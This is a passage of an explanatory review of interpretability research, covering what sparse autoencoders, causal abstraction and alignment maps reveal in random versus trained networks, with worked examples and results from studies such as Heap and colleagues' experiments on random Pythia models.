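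½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

The original had a plus sign before the second term. The table applies both versions to inputs of length one.

| Angle between the inputs | Squared distance before | Average squared distance after (corrected) | Share kept (corrected) | Share kept (2015 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.12 | 44% | 56% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.39 | 39% | 61% |
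| 90° | 2.00 | 0.68 | 34% | 66% |
| 180° | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 75% |

In the last row, the two inputs are exact opposites, so every unit that is on for one is off for the other, and the two outputs share no active units. Each output has an average squared length of ½, so the squared distance between them is 1, which matches the corrected formula.

The sign affects whether a random network helps to separate classes. With the plus sign, inputs at a small angle move together more than inputs at a large angle. Inputs from the same class usually lie at smaller angles to one another, so Giryes and colleagues concluded that random networks help to separate classes. Under the corrected formula, a random layer instead shrinks large distances most, which makes classification no easier. The layer still keeps between a quarter and a half of every squared distance, up to a small error, so nearby inputs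 stay near each other and distant ones stay fairly distant. Gulcu and Güngör add that the original experiments fit the correction, because in random networks the distances within classes and between classes changed in about the same proportion.

This supports a limited version of the view that random networks have real structure. A random network preserves similarities between its inputs, so a tool that groups activations by similarity should find groups. However, these will be groups that were already in the data, and the network does nothing to favour the distinctions that people care about.

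Giryes and colleagues also show that one can recover a layer's input from its output, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. For sparse data, the necessary width depends mostly on how many features are active at once. It grows like *k* log(*L*/*k*) for *k* active features out of *L*. That expression is about 23 for five out of 512, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The recovery procedure can be much more complicated than a linear reader, so the result shows that the layer preserves the information, but not how easily a later layer could use it.

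The theory covers only fully connected layers without attention. Its guarantee that all distances are close to their averages at once requires very wide layers. The required width grows with the inverse fourth power of the allowed error, so an error of 0.1 contributes a factor of 10,000. The averages in the table hold at any width, but individual distances in a narrow layer can be far from them.

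One of the theory's predictions held in a trained network. Under the theory, a random layer shrinks small angles by about 5%, which compounds over 16 layers to leave them at 0.44 of their original size. Giryes and colleagues measured angles between ImageNet photographs after 16 layers of a trained classifier and found that small angles had typically shrunk by about that much. Part of the geometry inside a trained network may come from its architecture, and a tool that measures this part should give similar results for trained and random weights.

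### Do random networks preserve sparse structure or create it?

A random network could have sparse activations either because it preserves sparse features already in its input or because it makes activations look sparse whatever the input. In the first case, a sparse autoencoder that finds those features has found something about the data. In the second, the autoencoder's latents may have nothing to do with the features of the data.

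Heap and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with artificial data. They placed 512 features at random directions in 256 dimensions and generated 10,000 samples, averaging about five active features each. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They passed the samples through a random two-layer network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units and 256 outputs, then trained separate sparse autoencoders on the network's inputs and outputs. As a control, they repeated this with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the artificial data but no sparse features.

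The researchers knew the true features of the inputs, so they could measure how well autoencoders recovered them from the inputs directly. For each true feature, they found the latent whose direction matched it best, then averaged how closely these pairs matched. The autoencoders recovered the true features almost perfectly when they had enough latents and a suitable penalty on active latents. So the tool does work when sparse features exist and nothing has transformed them.

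The team had no true directions to compare with for the outputs, so they used an indirect measure, the share of variation in the data that an autoencoder could explain at a given level of sparsity. If each data point really combines only a few features, an autoencoder should be able to reconstruct it well from few latents.

| Data given to the autoencoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs with sparse features | Much sparser than Gaussian inputs at the same explained variance |
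| Outputs for inputs with sparse features | Only slightly sparser than the outputs for Gaussian inputs |
| Outputs for Gaussian inputs | Fairly sparse, although the inputs had no sparse features |

The large gap between the two kinds of input nearly disappeared in the outputs, though it should have remained if the random network had only preserved structure. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of such networks are fairly sparse and that this sparsity hardly depends on the input. This is a problem for treating sparsity as a sign of recovered features, because Gaussian noise contains no sparse features to recover.

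The network's design may explain part of this. Its 256-dimensional output is a weighted sum of 1,024 hidden units. For any input, the ReLU turns many of those units off, so the network already resembles a large dictionary with some inactive entries. This can't be the whole explanation, because hundreds of hidden units would normally be on at once, compared with about five features in the artificial data.

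The sparsity measure may also exaggerate the effect. The main plots use the sum of the latents' absolute values, divided by the square root of their overall length. This number falls when all the activations shrink, and a random network can easily shrink them. Heap and colleagues also plotted the number of active latents, which is safer for comparing inputs with outputs because it doesn't depend on scale.

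The experiment also does not show that the random network destroyed the original features. Two sets of outputs can have equally sparse reconstructions even if only one of them carries the 512 features. The researchers generated the data, so they knew which features were active in every sample. One could therefore test preservation directly by checking whether each latent trained on the outputs is active when a particular feature is.

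The team then used the same procedure on real word vectors from GloVe, a published collection that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. The autoencoders reconstructed 400,000 GloVe vectors more sparsely than matching Gaussian noise, but the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. Passing the vectors and the noise through a random network made both look sparser. This experiment used a single random seed.

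So word vectors probably do have some sparse structure before a network processes them, as the preservation account requires. But a random network also seems to add apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. A defender of the real-structure reading can reply that the added sparsity is still a real property of the activations, so a tool that reports it is not wrong. That is fair, but a defender who argues this way gives up the more interesting claim that the latents stand for features of the text.

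### Random layers that do useful work

Another way to test whether random networks contain real structure is to try to use it. In a classic computer vision study, *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) built an image recognition system with two stages of random filters and trained only the classifier on top. It recognised almost 63% of the images in Caltech-101, a collection with about a hundred kinds of object, where guessing would get about 1% right. With learned filters, the system recognised a little over 65%. The random filters did this well only with the right nonlinear operations and pooling, which combines a filter's responses at neighbouring positions.

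Saxe and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained why. A random filter responds more strongly to some widths of stripe than to others. Sliding it over the image and pooling the responses gives a number that is high when stripes of the preferred width are present, wherever they are. That number is useful for recognising objects, and the architecture provides it without training. They concluded that a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods of the time was due to architecture alone. Trained networks have since improved enormously, so the small gap of 2009 is weak evidence about current classifiers, but the explanation of what random filters do is still valid.

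A result from neuroscience is harder to interpret. In *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained ...*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) compared versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the human inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They measured whether images that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activations in the network. An untrained variant of AlexNet matched the brain better than both the standard trained AlexNet and the same variant after training. The architecture alone may produce something brain-like, or this measure of similarity may mostly pick up simple visual properties, which a random network passes on and a trained one partly discards. Randomisation tests leave the same two explanations open. The evidence is also limited to a brief report on one variant of one architecture.

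In the most impressive case, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random initial weights. It trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the final activations into a prediction. The networks had two layers and 1,024 dimensions. The tasks were adding numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance.

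| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Whole network trained | Only the unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, new pairs | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

These figures are medians over ten random starts. The partly random transformers also beat a fully trained LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, which got 53% right on ten-digit addition. The token embeddings for modular addition formed a circle, as they do in fully trained transformers. In the marked-value task, an attention head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer linked the final marker to the right value. Researchers have found similar patterns in ordinary trained models.

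Zhong and Andreas think that training the embeddings steers the activations into a small subspace where the random layers already compute roughly what the task requires. This would explain why width matters so much. With only 16 dimensions, the same method reached 1.3% accuracy on modular addition, while a fully trained network of that size reached 97.2%. In another experiment, random transformers 512 dimensions wide were trained to imitate small networks, and their errors rose sharply as those networks grew from 12 to 32 dimensions.

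Training only the embeddings and unembedding works much less well on tasks that require a lot of stored information. When small transformers had to memorise arbitrary associations, this method reached 5%, compared with 81% for full training. On simple children's stories, a partly random transformer with 512 dimensions predicted text about as well as a fully trained one with 32, and it wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense. Random layers seem able to supply simple, general operations but not much knowledge.

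Reinforcement learning provides a recent example. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play Atari games through three convolutional layers with frozen random weights. Earlier agents of this kind had reached expert scores in Pong, so the random layers must have passed on where the ball and paddles were. But those agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained layers to reach an average score of zero.

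Much of the delay came from the similarity between Pong screens, which the random layers also passed on. Each screen is mostly the same bright background, so the network receives nearly identical inputs. Norton measured this similarity with the offset, which is how far the average input lies from zero compared with how much the inputs vary. Random layers left the offset roughly unchanged, and a formula predicted its typical value to within 25% in all 44 cases tested. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, the Pong agents reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, whereas none had reached it in 50 million without the subtraction.

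In Breakout, correcting the offset still left a large gap between random and trained layers, so trained layers must contribute something there that the correction does not. Most of these comparisons used one run per random encoder, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

### Is usable information a computation?

The main objection to the real-structure reading is that all of these successes needed a trained part. Jarrett's filters needed a trained classifier, the Atari agents needed trained later layers, and the transformers needed trained embeddings. The trained parts could use the information in the random networks, but it does not follow that the random networks were computing anything of interest. They may only have kept information from which training later selected what was useful.

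Modular addition supports this objection. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, the network got 47.9% of the training pairs right, so its random activations must have distinguished many of the pairs. On new pairs it got 0.4%, which is no better than guessing among 199 answers. The activations carried information about the input numbers, but not their sum in any form that the unembedding could learn to read. A tool would therefore have been right to report that the network represents the two numbers, but wrong to report that it adds them.

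One reply is that many explanation tools are used only to make the first kind of claim. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom. For claims near the top, they require an intervention on the feature and a measured change in behaviour. The "dog" reader in the five-word example is likewise evidence that the word is present, but not that the network uses it to produce its output.

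Another reply is that random layers do compute something, even if it is simple. A ReLU can make features linearly separable that were not separable before. In the marked-value task, the right answer depended on information that the frozen attention layers carried from one position to another. Training only the embeddings, with the unembedding left random, was enough for 100% accuracy on that task, on ten-digit addition and on balanced parentheses. An accurate account of how those networks reach their answers has to include what the random layers do.

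But which task the layers perform depends on the embeddings. The method reliably worked from different random starts, so the same frozen layers could presumably add numbers with one set of embeddings and check parentheses with another. The layers had the capacity for both tasks before the embeddings were trained, in the sense that suitable inputs would bring out either one, but it would be odd to say they were already doing both. Zhong and Andreas see this as a warning for people who study trained models by inspecting the weights alone, since the weights may allow many algorithms that the model never runs on natural data.

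## The view that many explanations fit any network

A third view is that the researcher's question may have many equally good answers, even if the tool measures accurately and the network has plenty of structure. The first two views assume that a network has one correct explanation, which a tool either finds or misses. If there are many, a tool that returns one of them has picked it more or less arbitrarily. Finding a plausible explanation of a random network is then not very surprising, because with enough candidates some will fit almost anything.

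Many explanations can fit a trained network too. Comparing it with random networks doesn't solve this problem, because two incompatible explanations of the trained network can both score far above any explanation of a random one.

### Four ways for an explanation to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failure modes that researchers often lump together as fragility.

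| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample of inputs or the random seed | The 16 voxels in the dead salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly | A weighted sum of pixels as a summary of a very rough function |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour |
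| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The tool measures one thing and the researcher claims another | A probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

The unreliable-tool reading covers estimation error and misspecification, since both give a poor description of the network. But much of the best evidence for this reading is a mismatch between a tool's output and what people claim from it, as when they take guided backpropagation's maps as reasons for a label. The real-structure reading also involves a mismatch, since on that reading the mistake is to claim that training created the information or that the network uses it. So the two readings often describe the same error and differ on whether its source is the tool or the claim.

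Non-identifiability, where a question has several right answers, fits neither reading. Larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons reduce estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches, but none of these methods narrows the right answers to one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces non-identifiability to two sources. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to choose among the explanations that the method allows. The animal detector from the five-word example, which picked out cat and dog, fits the labels "animal", "pet" and "common noun" equally well, and only testing more words could distinguish them. Probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders mostly have this problem. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects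 causal methods. For example, disabling a component of a language model may change nothing because other components compensate, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the hydra effect.

### Two pathways to the same output

The smallest example of overdetermination has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal units copy it, so A = X and B = X. The output is Y = A or B, which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. The network therefore outputs X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce that output.

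A circuit is a subset of a network's internal units that supposedly computes the network's output. The usual test sets every unit outside the circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. For the circuit {A}, this sets B to 0 and leaves Y = A = X, so {A} is perfectly faithful. By the same reasoning, so is {B}. The circuit {A, B} is also faithful, because it leaves no units to set to 0. Only the empty circuit fails, since it always outputs 0.

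Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that passes. Here {A} and {B} tie at one unit each, and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any choice between them would be arbitrary. The preference also rules out {A, B}, which is the best answer.

Setting A or B by hand settles which circuits describe the network correctly. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit without A predicts that setting A will not change the output.

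| Intervention | Network | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. If the five rows are equally common, {A} and {B} are each wrong a fifth of the time, regardless of how often X is 1. Setting A to 0 produces a small hydra effect, because the network still outputs X through B.

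*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this by treating an explanation *e* as a simple stand-in for the network that has to answer questions about it. The average error of the explanation is

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

Here *q* is a question drawn from a chosen distribution, such as "what is the output if A is 1?". The network's true answer is *q(C)*, the explanation's answer is *Sₑ(q)*, and *D* measures the difference. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest average error. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out other perfect explanations but can't add new ones.

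It is reassuring that four simple interventions were enough in this example, but anyone could see in advance which units to set. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will expose it.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 amounts to copying A's value from a run in which X was 1. This is called an interchange intervention. It is the main test in causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's details.

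A standard test case is a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. A good language model completes the sentence with "Juana". One proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, the order of the names. It outputs the name that came first if the order is ABBA (Juana, Kristi, Kristi, and so Juana next), and the name that came second if the order is ABAB.

To test the algorithm, a researcher runs the model on a second sentence with the order ABAB, such as one in which Tom and Mary find a coin and Tom gives it to someone. The researcher then copies only the order from this run into the run about Juana and Kristi. According to the algorithm, the model should now answer "Kristi". If it does, the swap counts towards the algorithm's interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

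Copying only the order is difficult because no single neuron has to contain it. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which turns the activations into a new list of numbers with some entries reserved for the order. They swap those entries, apply the map backwards to get ordinary activations, and let the model continue from there. Gradient descent adjusts the map, but not the model's weights, to make the answers after each swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. This means the map is trained on the same score that later serves as evidence, although researchers compute the final figure on swaps held back from training.

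### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for a task. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
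3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The mango sentence illustrates the proof. Since every sentence has its own activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input sentence, compute the order of the names and write it into one entry. The other entries keep everything else about the sentence. After the swap, the entries describe a combination such as "Juana and Kristi in the order ABAB". The backward map then only has to send this combination to activations from which the model outputs "Kristi", and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the inputs are countable, almost all possible activations are unused, which leaves room for the new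 combinations.

The full proof builds the map layer by layer. At each layer, it shows that the algorithm's variables can be read from their entries, that the output is right after any swap, and that the spare entries still record the earlier variables. In such a construction, the map carries out the algorithm. The network only needs to have a distinct code for every input and some way to produce every output.

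Sutter and colleagues also show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. A random transformer then loses no information about its input, which fits the real-structure reading well. But the fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, and a random transformer can't complete the mango sentence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the result as a proof that causal abstraction methods can explain random networks in general. The theorem establishes less than that, and the evidence about random networks comes from experiments.

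In these experiments, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the researchers looked for individual neurons to swap. The linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates them, possibly with a reflection. The nonlinear map is itself a neural network that can be inverted exactly.

The first task used four short lists of numbers. The network had to output whether the answer to "are the first two lists equal?" was the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". A small network with three layers learned this almost perfectly. One candidate algorithm computed both equalities before comparing them, another first computed only whether the first two lists were equal, and a third copied the first list. With nonlinear maps, IIA for the two equality algorithms was close to perfect at every layer. With linear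 maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, which on its own would look like evidence about where the network keeps these variables. The nonlinear map had ten layers, compared with the network's three. On a random version of the network, the most complex map still reached over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

The second task was the name task, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned it. With a nonlinear map in the middle layer, IIA was 100% for random models of every size. After full training, the two smallest models scored lower than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the small models' activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

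They also followed the largest of these models through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from random initialization onwards. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their performance roughly tracked the model's ability at the task.

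A random Pythia model can't complete the sentences at all, so a score of 100% can't mean that it completes them by the order of the names. The trained map must have supplied that ability. This is strong evidence that IIA is a poor measure when the map is very flexible, which supports the unreliable-tool reading at least as much as the third view.

The third view needs rival algorithms to fit the same network equally well, and the experiments support this less strongly than the theorem does. The two equality algorithms both fit, but they are hardly rivals, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. The algorithm that copies the first list is more of a rival, but it stayed at about 50% with every map, so the experiments did not achieve in practice what the theorem claims for any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small,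 which may be right.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

More direct evidence comes from networks small enough for a researcher to check every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability. One strategy finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. The other starts with an algorithm and searches the network for activations that correspond to its variables.

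Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations with both strategies, in random networks as well as trained ones. Even when they kept only the circuits that were faithful and minimal, many incompatible ones remained, as in the two-pathway example. They also found that several algorithms could match the same network and that a single algorithm could match several parts of it.

An exhaustive search is a good way to show that many explanations fit the same network, because the result can't depend on where the search happened to stop. It also finds circuits that an ordinary search would miss, since a tool that stops at its first success reports one circuit with a perfect score and doesn't indicate that there are others.

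Exhaustive search is only possible in toy networks, and the problem might be better or worse in a large language model. A large model has vastly more candidate circuits, so more of them could fit by accident. But it also has much richer behaviour, and an explanation that covered a lot of that behaviour would have to pass many more tests. Most published circuits cover one narrow behaviour, though, so the toy result is probably a good reason to be cautious about them. Three of the four researchers behind this study also wrote *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose case for non-identifiability relies heavily on the study.

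### Do simple maps solve the problem?

If flexible maps fit everything, one response is to allow only simple ones. The name task gives this some support, since linear maps did badly on the random model and well on the trained one. But causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and networks seem to store some things in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. The dilemma in their title is that researchers who insist on simple maps may miss such variables, while those who allow powerful maps may find variables that aren't there. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

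*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) further weakens the case for simple maps by describing how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

For example, suppose a model's activations after "The man" or "The woman" are two numbers (g, n). The number g records gender, −1 for male and 1 for female, and has no effect on the rest of the model. The number n controls the verb, which is "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are (−1, −1) for "The man" and (1, −1) for "The woman".

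The linear alignment map that turns (g, n) into (g, n − g) represents the man as (−1, 0) and the woman as (1, −2). Copying the woman's first entry into the man's list gives (1, 0). The backward map adds the first entry to the second, which gives (1, 1), and the model outputs "are". Copying the man's first entry into the woman's list gives (−1, −3) after the backward map, and the model still outputs "is". These are the results we would get if the model made verbs plural for women and singular for men. But the model never uses g, and only the backward map connects gender to the verb.

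*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly along one direction, another direction steers the output, and the separation is wide enough. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In the example above, a 45-degree rotation would move the man only to (0, 0), not quite far enough to produce a plural verb.

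The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the resulting entries, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This parasitic explanation is harmless because no linguist would propose such a rule.

The case of addition is more troubling, because the hypothesis was reasonable. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, and earlier researchers had suggested that a model might have an internal variable for the carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but the slightly more flexible map found something that passed the swap test.

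The team tested the plane that the map had picked out by moving the activations to many points in it and recording how the answer changed. The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. The corresponding directions lined up for a variable that the model plausibly does use, whether the subject of a verb is singular or plural. Removing the plane from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The same carry signal could also change answers by amounts other than ten, changes unrelated to carrying.

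Together these results make a convincing case that the map had built the link itself. They don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it could store one in a form that the map can't express. The removal test alone isn't conclusive either, because of the hydra effect. Researchers also disagree to some extent about when such links are illusions. Wu and colleagues (2024), replying to an earlier paper on similar cases, argued that an intervention isn't wrong merely because it uses directions that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* accepts this and objects only to joining directions that are causally unrelated, but it gives two sufficient conditions for "unrelated" rather than a general definition.

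All of these models were trained, so the results are only indirect evidence about random networks. A random network often has directions that separate its inputs, but it is less clear whether it has one that steers the output cleanly enough for the proof to apply.

### New inputs and new interventions

Another response is to require that an explanation work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA was low. A map that captured the order of the names should work for any names, so this one had presumably learned something about the particular names. This test is easy to run and would catch the kind of lookup that the proof relies on. An ordinary held-out set is not enough, because the maps did well on new sentences that reused the old names.

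Testing on new inputs doesn't settle every case, though. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} are each correct on every possible input, so only interventions can distinguish them from {A, B}. Parasites can also pass such tests: the gender map passed on held-out sentences, and there is no reason to expect it to fail on new ones as long as the model keeps recording gender. Better tests for parasites are to remove the supposed variable and see whether the model still works without it, or to check whether the same signal can produce effects that make no sense.

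*Parasite Features* points out that an alignment between an algorithm and a network could be the only one to pass the test and still be parasitic. So even a researcher who had solved non-identifiability would need evidence that the surviving explanation describes what the network does on its own.

### One true algorithm or a useful summary

Whether it is a problem for several explanations to fit the same network depends on what explanations are for. On the realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm and interpretability aims to find it, so two incompatible explanations can't both be right and more work is needed. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is a simplified model that helps people predict and control the network, and there can be as many good explanations as there are purposes.

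*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours pragmatism but doesn't reject realism. It argues that realists must first solve the identifiability problem, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Under pragmatism, it argues, researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, which explanation does best is a fact about the network, not a matter of taste. If several tie, an honest researcher reports them all. Researchers can still choose the criteria so that a favoured explanation wins, but they have to do so openly.

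A realist can say that the two-pathway network has a definite mechanism: two copies of X combined by an "or". The circuits {A} and {B} contradict each other only if each is presented as the whole mechanism. Both are true as claims about what is sufficient. A pragmatist can reply that "it copies X" is all anyone needs to predict the output, and that this summary is the same whichever unit does the copying.

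But a convenient explanation isn't always useful. Someone who wanted to stop the network from copying X and trusted the circuit {A} would switch off A, and the network would keep copying X through B. A pragmatist with this goal therefore needs the same interventions as the realist.

Being able to control a model doesn't prove that we understand it either. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that the field's success stories are multiplying fast, and a pragmatist will count these in its favour. The carry parasite in Llama would count as a success by that standard, since it reliably changes sums by ten, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to predict when the model will make a carrying error.

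Realism also has a difficulty, which gets worse as networks get larger. In the example, the only circuit that held up under every intervention contained all of the network's internal units. If an explanation of a large language model has to predict the result of every possible intervention, the only one left may be the model itself, which nobody can understand. People can follow perhaps a handful of interacting parts at once, so any explanation they can use will leave something out. A realist has to say which omissions are acceptable, and that seems hard to do without asking what the explanation is for.

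## What sparse autoencoder scores on random transformers show

A flexible alignment map can find an algorithm in a random Pythia model because the map itself adds the ability the model lacks. A sparse autoencoder is less able to do this, since it only learns to rebuild activations from a few latents. Yet Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores for these latents were about as high in random Pythia models as in trained ones. Researchers have argued about this result since the paper's first version appeared in January 2025. The autoencoder may invent its latents, or a high score may be too easy to get. It's also possible that the autoencoder and the score both work as designed, and people conclude too much from a high score.

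### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random ones: one with the weights it had before training, one with redrawn weights, and one with redrawn weights but the trained embeddings and unembedding. They also included the noise-input control, which kept the trained layers but gave no token a stable embedding.

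The autoencoders took their input from the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each block of a transformer adds its result. The team trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each one was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models.

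Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. For the largest model, that makes 262,144 latents, enough for about five per entry in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000. For each token, the autoencoder kept the 32 most active latents and set the rest to zero.

### How a latent gets its score

Because 262,144 latents are too many to read, the team drew 100 at random from each autoencoder. They gave a large language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, passages where a latent was most active, and it generated an explanation. The same model then used that explanation in a test called fuzzing.

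In fuzzing, special characters mark some of the tokens in each passage. In some passages the latent was active on the marked tokens, and in others it was not. The judging model gets the explanation and has to pick out the correctly marked passages. For a latent explained as "active on the word dog", a passage with "dog" marked is correct, and one with "barked" marked is wrong.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random correct example gets a higher rating than a random wrong one. Suppose the judge gives three correct examples ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and gives three wrong ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct example has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

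Fuzzing takes less compute than the older method, in which a language model predicts how strongly a latent activates on each token and researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations. It is also less demanding, because the judge only has to tell active tokens from inactive ones. An explanation that names one word suits fuzzing especially well, since the judge just checks whether that word is marked.

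### Similar scores at every size

At every model size, the ROC curves for the three random versions were much closer to the trained model's curve than to the noise-input control's. Scores rose with model size in all versions except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific as the autoencoders grow. This is plausible because the autoencoders for the smallest model had 32,768 latents, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so some tokens would have had to share a latent.

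Depth had a less uniform effect. In the three smallest models, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones, whether the model was trained or random. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no overall decline. In the largest model, the trained version's scores dropped in the later layers.

The team checked whether the similarity came from a poor choice of settings. In the 160-million-parameter model, the similarity persisted when they varied the dictionary size eightfold and when they halved the number of active latents. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million also made little difference in the two models they tried. Trained and random models also had similar curves under a second scoring method, detection, in which the judge picks out whole passages that activate the latent.

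As one check, the team trained very small autoencoders on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same. So an autoencoder can score high and still miss much of what is in the activations. Scores did fall sharply in the deeper layers, however, when the team trained an autoencoder on only a million tokens.

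### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Heap and colleagues also computed standard measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations, such as the share of variance explained. On these measures too, the random models were broadly closer to the trained model than to the control. The two versions with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than the version with its original initial weights did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations. The team guesses that the size of the weights matters, since training changes it and redrawing the weights keeps the trained size.

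Another standard measure, loss recovered, can't be used for this comparison. It measures how much of a model's ability to predict text survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Suppose a trained model has a prediction loss of 3.0. Replacing one layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 11.0, while replacing them with the reconstruction raises it only to 3.4. The reconstruction recovers (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 95%, of the ability that the zeros removed.

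A random model has no such ability to recover. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, and a random model does no better with its real activations. Replacing those activations with zeros may barely change the loss, in which case the formula divides by a number near zero and can give almost any result. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the measure as meaningful only for the trained model. That leaves random models without the one standard measure that connects an autoencoder to what its model does.

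### One token or many

An average score conceals what kind of latents earned it. To find out, Heap and colleagues measured whether each latent's activity falls on one token or spreads over many. They added up a latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples and converted the totals into shares. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

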